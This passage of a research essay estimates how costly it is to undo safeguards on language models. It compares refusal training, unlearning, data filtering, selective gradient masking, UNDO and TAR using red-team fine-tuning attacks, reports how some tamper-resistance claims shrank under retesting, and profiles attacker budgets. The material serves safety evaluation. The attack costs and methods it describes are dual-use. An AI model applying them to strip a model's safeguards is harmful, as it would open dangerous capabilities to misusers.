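Recovery costs can still rank safeguards when compute gets cheaper. If undoing one safeguard takes ten times as many tokens as undoing another on the same model, it will still take ten times as many after chip prices have halved. But cheaper expertise can change the ranking. Of the two models compared earlier, one needs 100 expert hours and $50 of compute, and the other needs 5 hours and $5,000 of compute. The first costs more to restore when expert work costs $100 an hour. If an agent does that work for $1 an hour, the first costs $150 to restore and the second costs $5,005.

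## How much do measured recovery costs differ between methods?

Stating a recovery cost is useful only if methods such as refusal training, unlearning and data filtering take different amounts of effort to undo. Otherwise, a developer could just say that someone can restore the skill. The measurements so far do show differences. In one study, undoing one treatment took 13 times as much training text as undoing another on a model of the same size. But researchers have mostly tested small models, and even their longest attack would cost only about $19 to $26 in compute if it ran efficiently.

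Some researchers fix a recovery threshold and record how much training a model needs to reach it, which gives a recovery cost for that attack. Most instead fix the amount of training and record how much of the skill came back. That shows only whether the recovery cost is above or below that amount, and only if someone specifies which score counts as recovery.

### Refusal training and unlearning

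Refusal training is the easiest method to undo. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that this can take a few minutes on a laptop costing about $400.

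A few hundred training steps are usually enough to undo unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes attacks on three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Each attack used 200 training steps of eight examples, or 1,600 in total, and none of the three versions withstood the attacks. The paper's own method, K-FADE, resisted best when the training text was unrelated Wikipedia articles, but it also failed when the text was about the unlearned subject.

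K-FADE does have an advantage for closed models, because the developer can store the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it again after a customer fine-tunes the model. The same treatment may therefore be easy to undo for someone who holds the weights but hard for someone who can only fine-tune through the developer's interface.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses an even smaller attack, with 50 documents, five passes through them and four examples per step. If each document counts as one example, that is about 63 steps. The attack is deliberately small because the aim is to rank unlearning methods by how easily the skill returns. The paper reports results at only one budget and acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. This is a sensible way to rank methods at that budget, but the order could change at a larger one because recovery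 curves can cross.

O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that used fine-tuning to bring out biology knowledge in models with at least a billion weights. The longest run in each study ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and the largest number of distinct examples ranged from 2 to about 54,000. In some cases the testers trained for much longer than they needed to, so "a few hundred steps" is better read as an upper limit on the training needed to undo unlearning.

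### Data filtering

The attack on the 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* was longer than any of these, with up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 24,000 specialist papers, going through the set twice. Two of the runs changed all the weights, and two trained only small add-on modules. The paper doesn't give a score at which the skill would count as restored, so the filtered models' resistance is best read as a lower limit for this attack. Rosati and colleagues have already disputed it with a retest.

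This attack had 3.3 times as many steps as the longest earlier run. Measured in examples (steps times batch size, so repeats count), it was 2.5 times as long, with 160,000 against at most 64,000 in any earlier study. O'Brien and colleagues claim an improvement of "more than an order of magnitude" in how much training the defences survived.

O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a comparable collection. They say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects the results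 of training on it.

One of their experiments shows that the choice of text matters. Instead of the specialist papers, they fine-tuned on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had rated most relevant, all of which the filter would have removed. After 150 million tokens of each, the papers had raised WMDP-Bio scores more, especially when the model rated each answer separately. A recovery cost in tokens therefore needs a description of the text used.

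Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped against prompts containing worked examples and against direct manipulation of the model's internal activity, but it helped little, if at all, against fine-tuning. Adding false biology documents to the training text gave no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

None of the defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it a passage containing the answer, so the 300-million-token figure applies to fine-tuning alone.

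Filtering may also work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training text, but does little to prevent tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

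### Confining a subject to part of the network

Filtering depends on correct labels, and some labels in a large collection of text will be wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests selective gradient masking, a training method meant to tolerate such mistakes. Before training, the researchers reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being about that subject can change only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as safe, the researchers switch off the reserved part so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

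The method relies on the model already handling the subject in the reserved weights, so that unlabelled text about the subject also changes mainly those weights. This seems to happen. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. The training text included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens.

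One experiment trained models with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, using different methods to remove biology, and measured how much further training restored it. A model counted as recovered once its loss on biology articles matched that of a model trained on everything. The model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts internal activity, recovered after 50 steps, which included 13 million tokens of biology. The model trained with selective gradient masking took 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology, about seven times as many.

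Filtering did about as well as selective gradient masking, though. A model trained without the biology articles took 325 steps and 85 million tokens. One trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and earth-science articles took 350 steps, the same as selective gradient masking. Selective gradient masking therefore has a sevenfold advantage over unlearning but hardly any over filtering.

Some of the resistance may also come from general weakness. Selective gradient masking made the model slightly worse at other subjects, about as much as cutting training compute by 5% would. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, so that all the models were equally good at other subjects, the masked model's lead over the weaker filter disappeared later in fine-tuning. The method's main attraction is that it keeps more of the neighbouring subjects than strict filtering does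 while learning less biology from them.

### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering and selective gradient masking both have to start before pretraining. Lee and colleagues propose UNDO ("Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs"), a method for models that have already been trained. It builds on their finding that a new network trained to copy another model's outputs doesn't learn skills that those outputs no longer show.

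The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. The next step is to make a damaged copy of the result by mixing its weights with random numbers:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

The value of α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network is kept, and β sets the size of the noise. If both are 1, the copy is a fresh network. The developer then repairs the copy by training it to imitate the unlearned model (distillation). More damage should destroy more of the hidden skill, but the repair then takes more compute.

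Lee and colleagues tried this on a model with 100 million weights that had learned English and Korean, with Korean as the unwanted skill, and on an arithmetic model that was supposed to lose multiplication and division. They attacked each model with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning at several settings and used the result from the setting that worked best for the attacker. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the compute used for repair. For arithmetic, resistance improved little until α reached 0.55.

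At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered text, while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering added less than 1% to training compute, but a developer with a finished model would need a new training run to use it.

Since the attacks had fixed lengths, these results show that UNDO performs close to filtering but don't give a recovery cost for either. Results were weaker on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights. UNDO made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP's biology and hacking questions, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as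 the original pretraining. This is plausible, but until someone tests a longer repair phase, the evidence that UNDO can match filtering comes from very small models.

### Token filtering and its two ratios

Rathi and Radford report two easily confused ratios for token-level filtering: a 7,000-fold slowdown and a 13-fold difference in fine-tuning. Both come from models with 1.8 billion weights and medicine as the unwanted subject, but only the 13-fold difference measures the resources needed for an attack.

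The 7,000-fold figure applies to the filtered model before anyone attacks it. Rathi and Radford estimated from a series of unfiltered models that an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute would have the same loss on medical text.

The ratio is so large partly because loss falls very slowly as compute grows, which means a moderate gap in loss can correspond to a very large gap in compute. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, using 7,000 times as much compute would lower the loss by only 36%, since 7,000 to the power −0.05 is about 0.64.

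The 13-fold figure is the ratio between the amounts of fine-tuning on medical papers that the token-filtered model and an RMU-treated model needed to match the unfiltered model. It doesn't measure how either amount compares with training a model from scratch.

They also tested a milder kind of token filtering, called loss masking, in which the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The results at 1.8 billion weights were as follows, with a dash for a missing value:

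| Treatment | Slowdown in pretraining compute | Fine-tuning tokens, as a multiple of those for RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | — | 1 |
| Document filtering | About 30 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | — | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | Over 7,000 | 13 |

Removing tokens beats removing documents by a factor of more than 200 on the first measure and less than 9 on the second. The two measures can even rank treatments differently by strength. The RMU model began the attack with three times the loss of the token-filtered model, so it seemed to have much less medical knowledge. But its loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps, and it recovered first.

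Document filtering has a surprisingly small lead over RMU in Rathi and Radford's results. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, filtered models took 6.5 to 7 times as many steps as the RMU model, and O'Brien and colleagues report a lead of more than tenfold over treatments applied after pretraining. The difference is likely due in part to how much relevant text each filter missed. About 77% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's collection contained some medical tokens, but their document filter flagged only 18% as medical, so a lot of medical text stayed in. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test. A developer who reports only that it "filtered the data" therefore tells readers little about the recovery cost.

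### How the costs change with model size

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The slowdown in pretraining compute increased as the models grew, which makes filtering look more effective on larger models. But under every treatment, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining compute. The share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's lead over unlearning should widen as models get bigger.

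Recovery can take more compute on a larger model even when it takes a smaller share of the pretraining compute. Rathi and Radford gave each model training text roughly in proportion to its size, so pretraining compute grew with the square of the number of weights. If models of every size needed the same number of fine-tuning tokens, attacking a model ten times larger would take ten times the compute, but only a tenth of the share.

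This bears on the power law in the essay on tamper resistance, in which recovery cost grows with the number of weights raised to the power k. If the share falls in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power −a, then

k = 2 − a

The essay's harder cases require *k* to be above 1, so the share has to fall more slowly than the model grows. Rathi and Radford's curves could be used to estimate *a*, but they stop at 1.8 billion weights, and the essay's table covers models of 70 and 700 billion.

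There is little other evidence on model size. *Beyond Data Filtering* found that less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the main part of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. That is encouraging, but it measures what the model retains, not the cost of recovering the rest. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt.

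### From tokens to dollars

By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ weights) × (3 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

During pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues' H100 chips averaged 5.58 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 56% of their theoretical maximum. At that speed, the attack takes about 6.2 chip-hours. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs about $19. Using the factor of 8.32 that they measured for their own runs, instead of 6, raises the cost to about $26.

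The estimate of about $200 in *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* is roughly ten times the bare cost of one efficient run, but it is a fair allowance for a real attempt. At $3 an hour, $200 would pay for 67 chip-hours. A single run would need that many only if the chips ran at about 5% of their maximum speed, which is slow even for fine-tuning. But an attacker would rarely get everything right the first time, and $200 would pay for seven or eight runs at $26 each.

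Under the assumptions behind the $19 estimate, training a model with 700 billion weights on the same 300 million tokens would cost about $1,900. Even at that size, compute would be a small part of the total cost if O'Brien and colleagues are right that the text could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The differences between treatments therefore matter more for data than for compute. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology and the strictly filtered one 92 million. The compute costs about 6 cents for the first and 42 cents for the second. But the papers in the *Deep Ignorance* attack averaged roughly 6,000 tokens each, so the same token counts amount to about 2,000 and 15,000 papers. This difference hardly matters if anyone can download the papers, but it could determine whether the attack is practical if an expert has to find and check each one.

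Marosi and Antal state that fine-tuning on less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens was enough to restore Rathi and Radford's models, which gives a rough ceiling on the absolute cost. If the largest model was trained on 20 tokens per weight, the usual rule for models like these, it saw about 36 billion tokens, so recovery took fewer than about 73 million. Dividing by the ratios above gives ceilings for the other treatments and would put document filtering below 9 million tokens. The cost for document filtering in *Beyond Data Filtering* was 85 to 92 million tokens, although its model was much smaller. The subjects, filters and training text also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about which filter was better, but it shows how far apart two costs for nominally the same treatment can be.

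The table below puts the measurements in common units. Token counts for *Beyond Data Filtering* include the half of the fine-tuning text that was not about biology. The dollar figures assume $3 a chip-hour and the chip speed from *Deep Ignorance*, which is probably too fast for the smaller models. They exclude the cost of data, labour and failed attempts. Thresholds differ between studies, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. A dash marks a missing value.

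| Treatment and source | Weights | Recovery threshold | Steps or time | Tokens | FLOP | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, The Irish Times | — | Answers requests it used to refuse | Under 10 minutes | — | — | — |
| Unlearning, three methods, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* | 7 billion | — | Within 200 steps | — | — | — |
| Unlearning with RMU, *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million | Untreated model's loss | 50 steps | 26 million | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ | $0.06 |
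| Filtering, biology only, *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million | Untreated model's loss | 325 steps | 170 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | $0.39 |
| Filtering, related subjects too, *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million | Untreated model's loss | 350 steps | 184 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | $0.42 |
| Selective gradient masking, *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million | Untreated model's loss | 350 steps | 184 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | $0.42 |
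| Unlearning with RMU, Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Untreated model's loss | — | Under 6 million | Under 7 × 10¹⁶ | Under $0.10 |
| Document filtering, Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Untreated model's loss | — | Under 9 million | Under 1 × 10¹⁷ | Under $0.15 |
| Token filtering by loss masking, Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Untreated model's loss | — | Under 17 million | Under 2 × 10¹⁷ | Under $0.30 |
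| Token filtering by removal, Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Untreated model's loss | — | Under 73 million | Under 8 × 10¹⁷ | Under $1.20 |
| UNDO, Lee and colleagues | 100 million | — | — (attacks of up to 500 steps) | — | — | — |
| Document filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | — | Over 10,000 steps | Over 300 million | Over 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | Over $19 |

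## Can a measured recovery cost be trusted?

The true recovery cost is the price of the cheapest procedure open to an actor, and a test covers only some of those procedures. If the test itself is sound, the measured cost can be too high but never too low. In symbols, let T be the procedures that the testers tried and F all those open to the actor:

min r(f) over successful f in T ≥ min r(f) over successful f in F

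The inequality holds because T is part of F.

Suppose testers try 20 set-ups that cost up to $500 each. If three restore the skill and the cheapest costs $120, the recovery cost is at most $120, whatever anyone discovers later. If none works, the testers can't conclude that the recovery cost is above $500, because an untried set-up might work for $50. The same goes for the "over $19" given for document filtering in the table above.

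A failed run may not even show that the procedure is bad, because fine-tuning involves chance. If a procedure works 45% of the time, five runs will all fail about one time in twenty.

Comparisons between treatments have the same weakness. If one treatment takes 13 times as much text to undo as another, it may be 13 times as strong, or the testers may have found a less effective attack on it.

Cryptographers also face this problem. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats a figure based on published attacks as an upper bound on the true security. The bound tightens as cryptanalysis improves.

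A real lower bound would have to come from theory. Rosati and colleagues define recovery time as the fewest training steps that any attack in a stated family needs, so a guarantee would be a minimum number of steps that holds for every attack in that family. They prove that measuring how much information a released model holds about a skill can never guarantee more than one step. In one of their experiments, a very small language model took 280 steps to recover a skill after unlearning. After a change that left all its answers the same, it took 25. That comparison rests on a single run, but the proof doesn't depend on it. A guarantee would need to limit the progress an attacker can make along every permitted path, and they leave that problem open.

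### TAR: from thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a defence called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first applied unlearning to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. In each of 750 rounds, they simulated attackers fine-tuning the model for up to 64 steps, then adjusted its weights so that the attacked model would stay as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text. They tested the safeguard against 28 attacks and reported that it survived as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

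Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of those attacks, each 1,000 steps long, with the original code. According to the TAR paper, two had left the model's WMDP-Bio score at chance and the third had raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the training examples. The original results fell within the range they saw, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score of about 70%. Based on their rough compute estimate, all 15 runs together would cost less than $20 at the chip speed and price assumed in the table above.

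Small changes to the training settings made the attacks work more consistently, with no noticeable increase in compute. Replacing the original training software with a widely used library also made them more consistent. Qi and colleagues traced much of the resistance to instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which a more careful attacker can avoid. The score also largely came back when they trained the model on text it was never supposed to forget, which suggests that much of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

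Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. Their own tests had missed this because a software fault overrode their random seeds, so the test attacks used only data orders already used in training. After they fixed the fault, the model still resisted nearly all their attacks for 500 steps across different data orders. In the final version of the paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) changed "thousands of steps" to "hundreds" and reduced the attacker's assumed budget from between 1,000 and 5,000 steps to about 500.

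Even the smaller claim holds only for some attacks. In the final version, the model's average score on WMDP-Bio after 26 attacks was 35%. Eighteen of the attacks left it at 30% or below, but the most successful one raised it to 68%. The average is useful for comparing defences, but the recovery cost depends on the most successful attack, since an attacker needs only that one. The attacks ran for 500 steps by default, so if the threshold is 90% of the lost performance, TAR's recovery cost is probably no more than about 500 steps.

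Qi and colleagues had already objected to the averaging in the first version. Attacks that trained only small add-on modules had largely broken TAR in that version too, but they made up 2 of the 28 attacks. Twenty of the 28 fine-tuned the model on the same data with different settings, so the 28 attacks amounted to far fewer independent attempts.

Qi and colleagues also retested RepNoise, which Rosati and others had developed to keep a model from answering harmful questions after fine-tuning, and found the same problem as with TAR. At two of the three learning rates they tried, the model from the worst of five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also brought back much of the harmful behaviour. About 75% of the questions in the original RepNoise test had also appeared in the training data.

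### More systematic searches

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, proposed tampering as a general tool for testing models and compared it to testing a building under loads well beyond those it will carry. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, saved eight versions from each, and added a released TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five through prompts and six by changing the weights or internal activity. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best version from four of the methods, with a conversation score to show how useful the model remained.

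| Treatment | Before attack | Best prompting attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking worked almost perfectly. The fine-tuning attacks behind these results used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

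TAR resisted recovery at 16 steps, but the model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance would be little help to a developer who wants to release a useful product.

Che and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning could stand in for prompting attacks that nobody has thought of yet. On 64 of the 65 models, their best fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of the five prompting attacks. On 60 models, fine-tuning also matched or beat a private UK AI Security Institute attack that most of the team could not see. These results suggest that developers of closed models could use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what users might achieve with prompts. Still, the number of exceptions rose from one to five with the private attack, and all 65 models were versions of the same original model.

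Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, searched harder for good attack settings. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, with 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 in total. They scored each attacked model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and excluded attacks that reduced its general knowledge by more than 10%. Every model reached at least 0.74.

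Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who used only that attack would have missed the strongest one on the other seven.

The same project shows that a developer could truthfully report a low or a high harmfulness score, depending on the attack budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On one model, this reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, no defence they tuned in this way kept the score below 0.82.

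Most of the models had no more than 8 billion weights, although smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The experiments also covered only models that refuse harmful requests, not models that lack the knowledge to answer them, so they provide little evidence about the cost of recovering a capability that data filtering kept a model from learning.

Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences last several hundred steps when other people test them. The figure for TAR fell by roughly as much.

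*TAMPERTEST*, in which Dahlgren and Muhamed tracked scores throughout 500 steps of fine-tuning, ranked TAR last of 11 models. The TAR model's average error rate on WMDP-Bio, where more errors suggest a safer model, was about 92%. Guessing on four-option questions gives an error rate of only 75%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its average accuracy on general tests was 14%, and Dahlgren and Muhamed attribute the ranking to a collapse in general ability. The low WMDP-Bio score is therefore poor evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

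Each test used only 100 questions, so a single score has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. Three of the Llama models, one of which had a special defence, scored between 0.316 and 0.321 overall. We can't tell from differences this small which model is harder to tamper with.

### When the score is wrong

Measured recovery costs can also be too low, because a proxy test may not track the dangerous skill. A model might regain its score on multiple-choice questions and still be unable to help anyone carry out a project. A proxy test can also make the cost look too high by missing ability the model still has. The first released TAR model scored at chance in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format and had graders read the full answers, it scored above 45%, recovering over two-fifths of the lost performance without any training. The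 cause was biology text in the data that the model was supposed to retain. Tamirisa and colleagues removed the text and trained a new model, which no longer had the fault.

A tester who counts an attack as successful whenever the model stops refusing can mistake recovered willingness for recovered skill, because a model that answers confidently and wrongly will look fully restored. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that makes a model give fatally flawed answers after an attacker removes its refusals. The defence worked on seven of the eight models tested, and judges found such flaws in 51% to 90% of those models' answers. An attacker who asks many times might still get a correct answer, but would have to recognise which answer was correct.

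Tampering can also damage the skill it is supposed to restore, which is why Hossain and colleagues set their 10% limit. When they attacked Qwen3-8B to maximise harmful answers without the limit, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 59% to 18%. The model seemed more dangerous on the harmfulness measure, but it would probably have been much less useful to a criminal. On the other hand, if a clumsy attack wrecks a model, the tester may record a failure where a gentler attack would have restored the skill.

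Some recovery routes fall outside the tested budget. An attacker can put the missing knowledge in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models, or fine-tune the model on the outputs of another model that already has related skills. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also reports that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning are still easy to break with methods that need fewer resources and no training. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning should report the result as the cost of recovery by fine-tuning.

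### What would make an estimate credible

Independent attackers would help most. If there is a way to recover the capability with few resources, and each of five teams has an even chance of finding it, the probability that all five miss it is about 3% if they work independently. If they all use the same methods, it stays close to 50%. In Che and colleagues' experiments, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, so running more attacks of a familiar kind adds less evidence than running the same number of independent ones.

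Testers should also state how hard they searched. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which means it can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover an expert with explosives. For models, they recommend that testers repeat each attack with different random seeds, report the worst result and use well-tested software. They also want developers to limit their claims to the attacks they have examined properly.

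*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does something similar for prompting attacks by estimating the dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak. It gives separate figures for an attacker who first screens candidates cheaply and one who tests every candidate in full. It also accounts for how different the successful attacks are, since ten versions of one idea leave a model less exposed than ten separate weaknesses do.

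Lack of money is rarely a good reason to make only a few recovery attempts, since at $30 a run, $10,000 would pay for more than 300. Expert time is harder to find, and Casper and colleagues note that there is still little shared infrastructure for this kind of testing.

A bounty could attract attackers the developer doesn't know. Suppose the prize for restoring a skill is $10,000. Someone who thinks a $1,000 attempt has a one-in-five chance of success has a reason to try, because the expected winnings are $2,000. If nobody claims the prize for a year, that is some evidence that few people see a way to restore the skill at similar cost and odds. It is weaker evidence about people who would rather keep a method secret than collect the prize. The developer would also have to offer the prize for restoring a harmless substitute, since paying people to restore a dangerous skill would create the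 model it wants to prevent. The estimate would then depend on how well the substitute matches the dangerous skill.

The last option is to extrapolate from recovery curves to untested budgets. Dahlgren and Muhamed record the curves but do not extend them, and the history of TAR is a reason for caution. In the corrected tests, the attacked model's loss stayed high for 500 steps in all five repeats, then varied widely between repeats. Anyone extrapolating from the first 500 steps would have predicted that the skill would never return.

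A forecast would need curves from several attacks, each repeated several times, and an uncertainty range that widens further from the data. Testers could check their method by predicting the result of a run ten times as long and then doing the run. For a model the size of TAR's, 5,000 steps would cost only about $7 of compute at the rates above, so running the attack makes more sense than forecasting its result. Forecasts would be most useful for budgets too large to test, such as a state's.

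## Whose resources should the budget assume?

A biotechnology company with its own laboratory data and spare chips may easily restore a capability that a student can't restore for $1,000. A recovery budget therefore needs a specified actor class, meaning a group of possible misusers defined by money, skill, time and access.

Developers already describe such people in their safety policies, mostly in vague terms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions from twelve developers. The most complete comes from the AI company Magic, which imagined a malicious actor as able as a talented computer-science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of compute. Meta's policy mentions "low and moderate skill actors", and Zhang asks what separates the two. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any actors. Major developers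 of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no descriptions, although they can't withdraw a model after release.

Zhang suggests describing an actor by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would settle the description before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. That would stop them from choosing an actor after seeing which ones the model withstands.

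### From a novice to a state

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, sorts attackers who might steal a model's weights into five categories of "operational capacity". The weakest is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000, and the third is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. The fourth is an ordinary operation by a leading state, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. The fifth is a state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion.

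The table applies RAND's figures to people who want to restore a skill, and adds three actors that don't fit the scale. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Who restores the skill | Data | Money for compute and everything else | Expertise | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Public text, with little ability to judge it | Up to $1,000 | Can follow instructions or run an AI agent | Open weights, or an ordinary user account |
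| Skilled individual | Public papers, chosen with some care | Up to $10,000 | Has fine-tuned models, may know little biology | The same, plus any fine-tuning the developer sells |
| Funded group | Can pay specialists to write and check examples | Up to $1 million | About ten professionals | The same, plus some chance of stealing closed weights |
| Company | Its own research data | Often millions | Full-time engineers and scientists | Open weights, or a business contract |
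| State | Private or secret collections | $10 million to $1 billion | 100 to 1,000 specialists | Open weights, or stolen closed ones |
| Firm acting by accident | Its own research data | Whatever it was going to spend anyway | Full-time staff, none of them looking for the danger | The same as any company |
| AI system | What it can find or write | What its operator allows | The model's own | Its own weights, if it can reach them |

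Judging by the measured costs, almost anyone could afford the compute. An attack ten times as long as the longest one in *Deep Ignorance* would use roughly $190 to $260 of compute, which even the amateur could pay. But if O'Brien and colleagues are right that a suitable collection of text might cost tens of thousands of dollars, a funded group could afford it and a skilled individual couldn't.

Each of RAND's categories includes everything the weaker ones can do. This is a reasonable simplification for theft, but ten professional hackers may know less biology than one virologist working alone. Even for theft, the simplification fits less well in RAND's third category, which groups criminal gangs with insiders who have much less money but already work at the target company.

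Access matters mainly for closed models, whose weights an actor would have to steal before changing them freely. Google DeepMind argues, in a policy Zhang quotes, that the actors who would gain most from help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of RAND's third category. If so, a novice's budget for a closed model covers only prompting and whatever fine-tuning the developer offers.

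Dollar budgets also understate what a state can do. RAND points out that a state that has already built its tools pays far less for one more operation than the full cost of developing the attack. Likewise, a state with its own computing centre and weapons scientists would pay little extra to restore a model's missing skill, so pricing that work at market rates makes the model look safer than it is.

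### OpenAI's seven-figure adversary

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI described a specific adversary and tried to do what that adversary would do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect data on dangerous subjects. The attacker could spend, for example, a seven-figure dollar sum on compute, but lacked the expertise and compute to train such a model from scratch.

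The top of that range may be enough to pay for training from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $6.3 million at $3 an hour. An attacker with $1 million could buy about a sixth of that compute, and one with $7 million could buy all of it. The richer attacker would still need expertise, data and enough money to cover failed attempts.

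Wallace and colleagues further trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, mainly with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They also trained one version to search the web and answer biology questions, and another to solve 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

On four internal biology tests, the biology version did about as well as OpenAI's closed o3 model on one and worse on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model. Most of the improvement came from ending refusals and from the web browser. The model was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

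OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't reach "High" in biology or hacking either.

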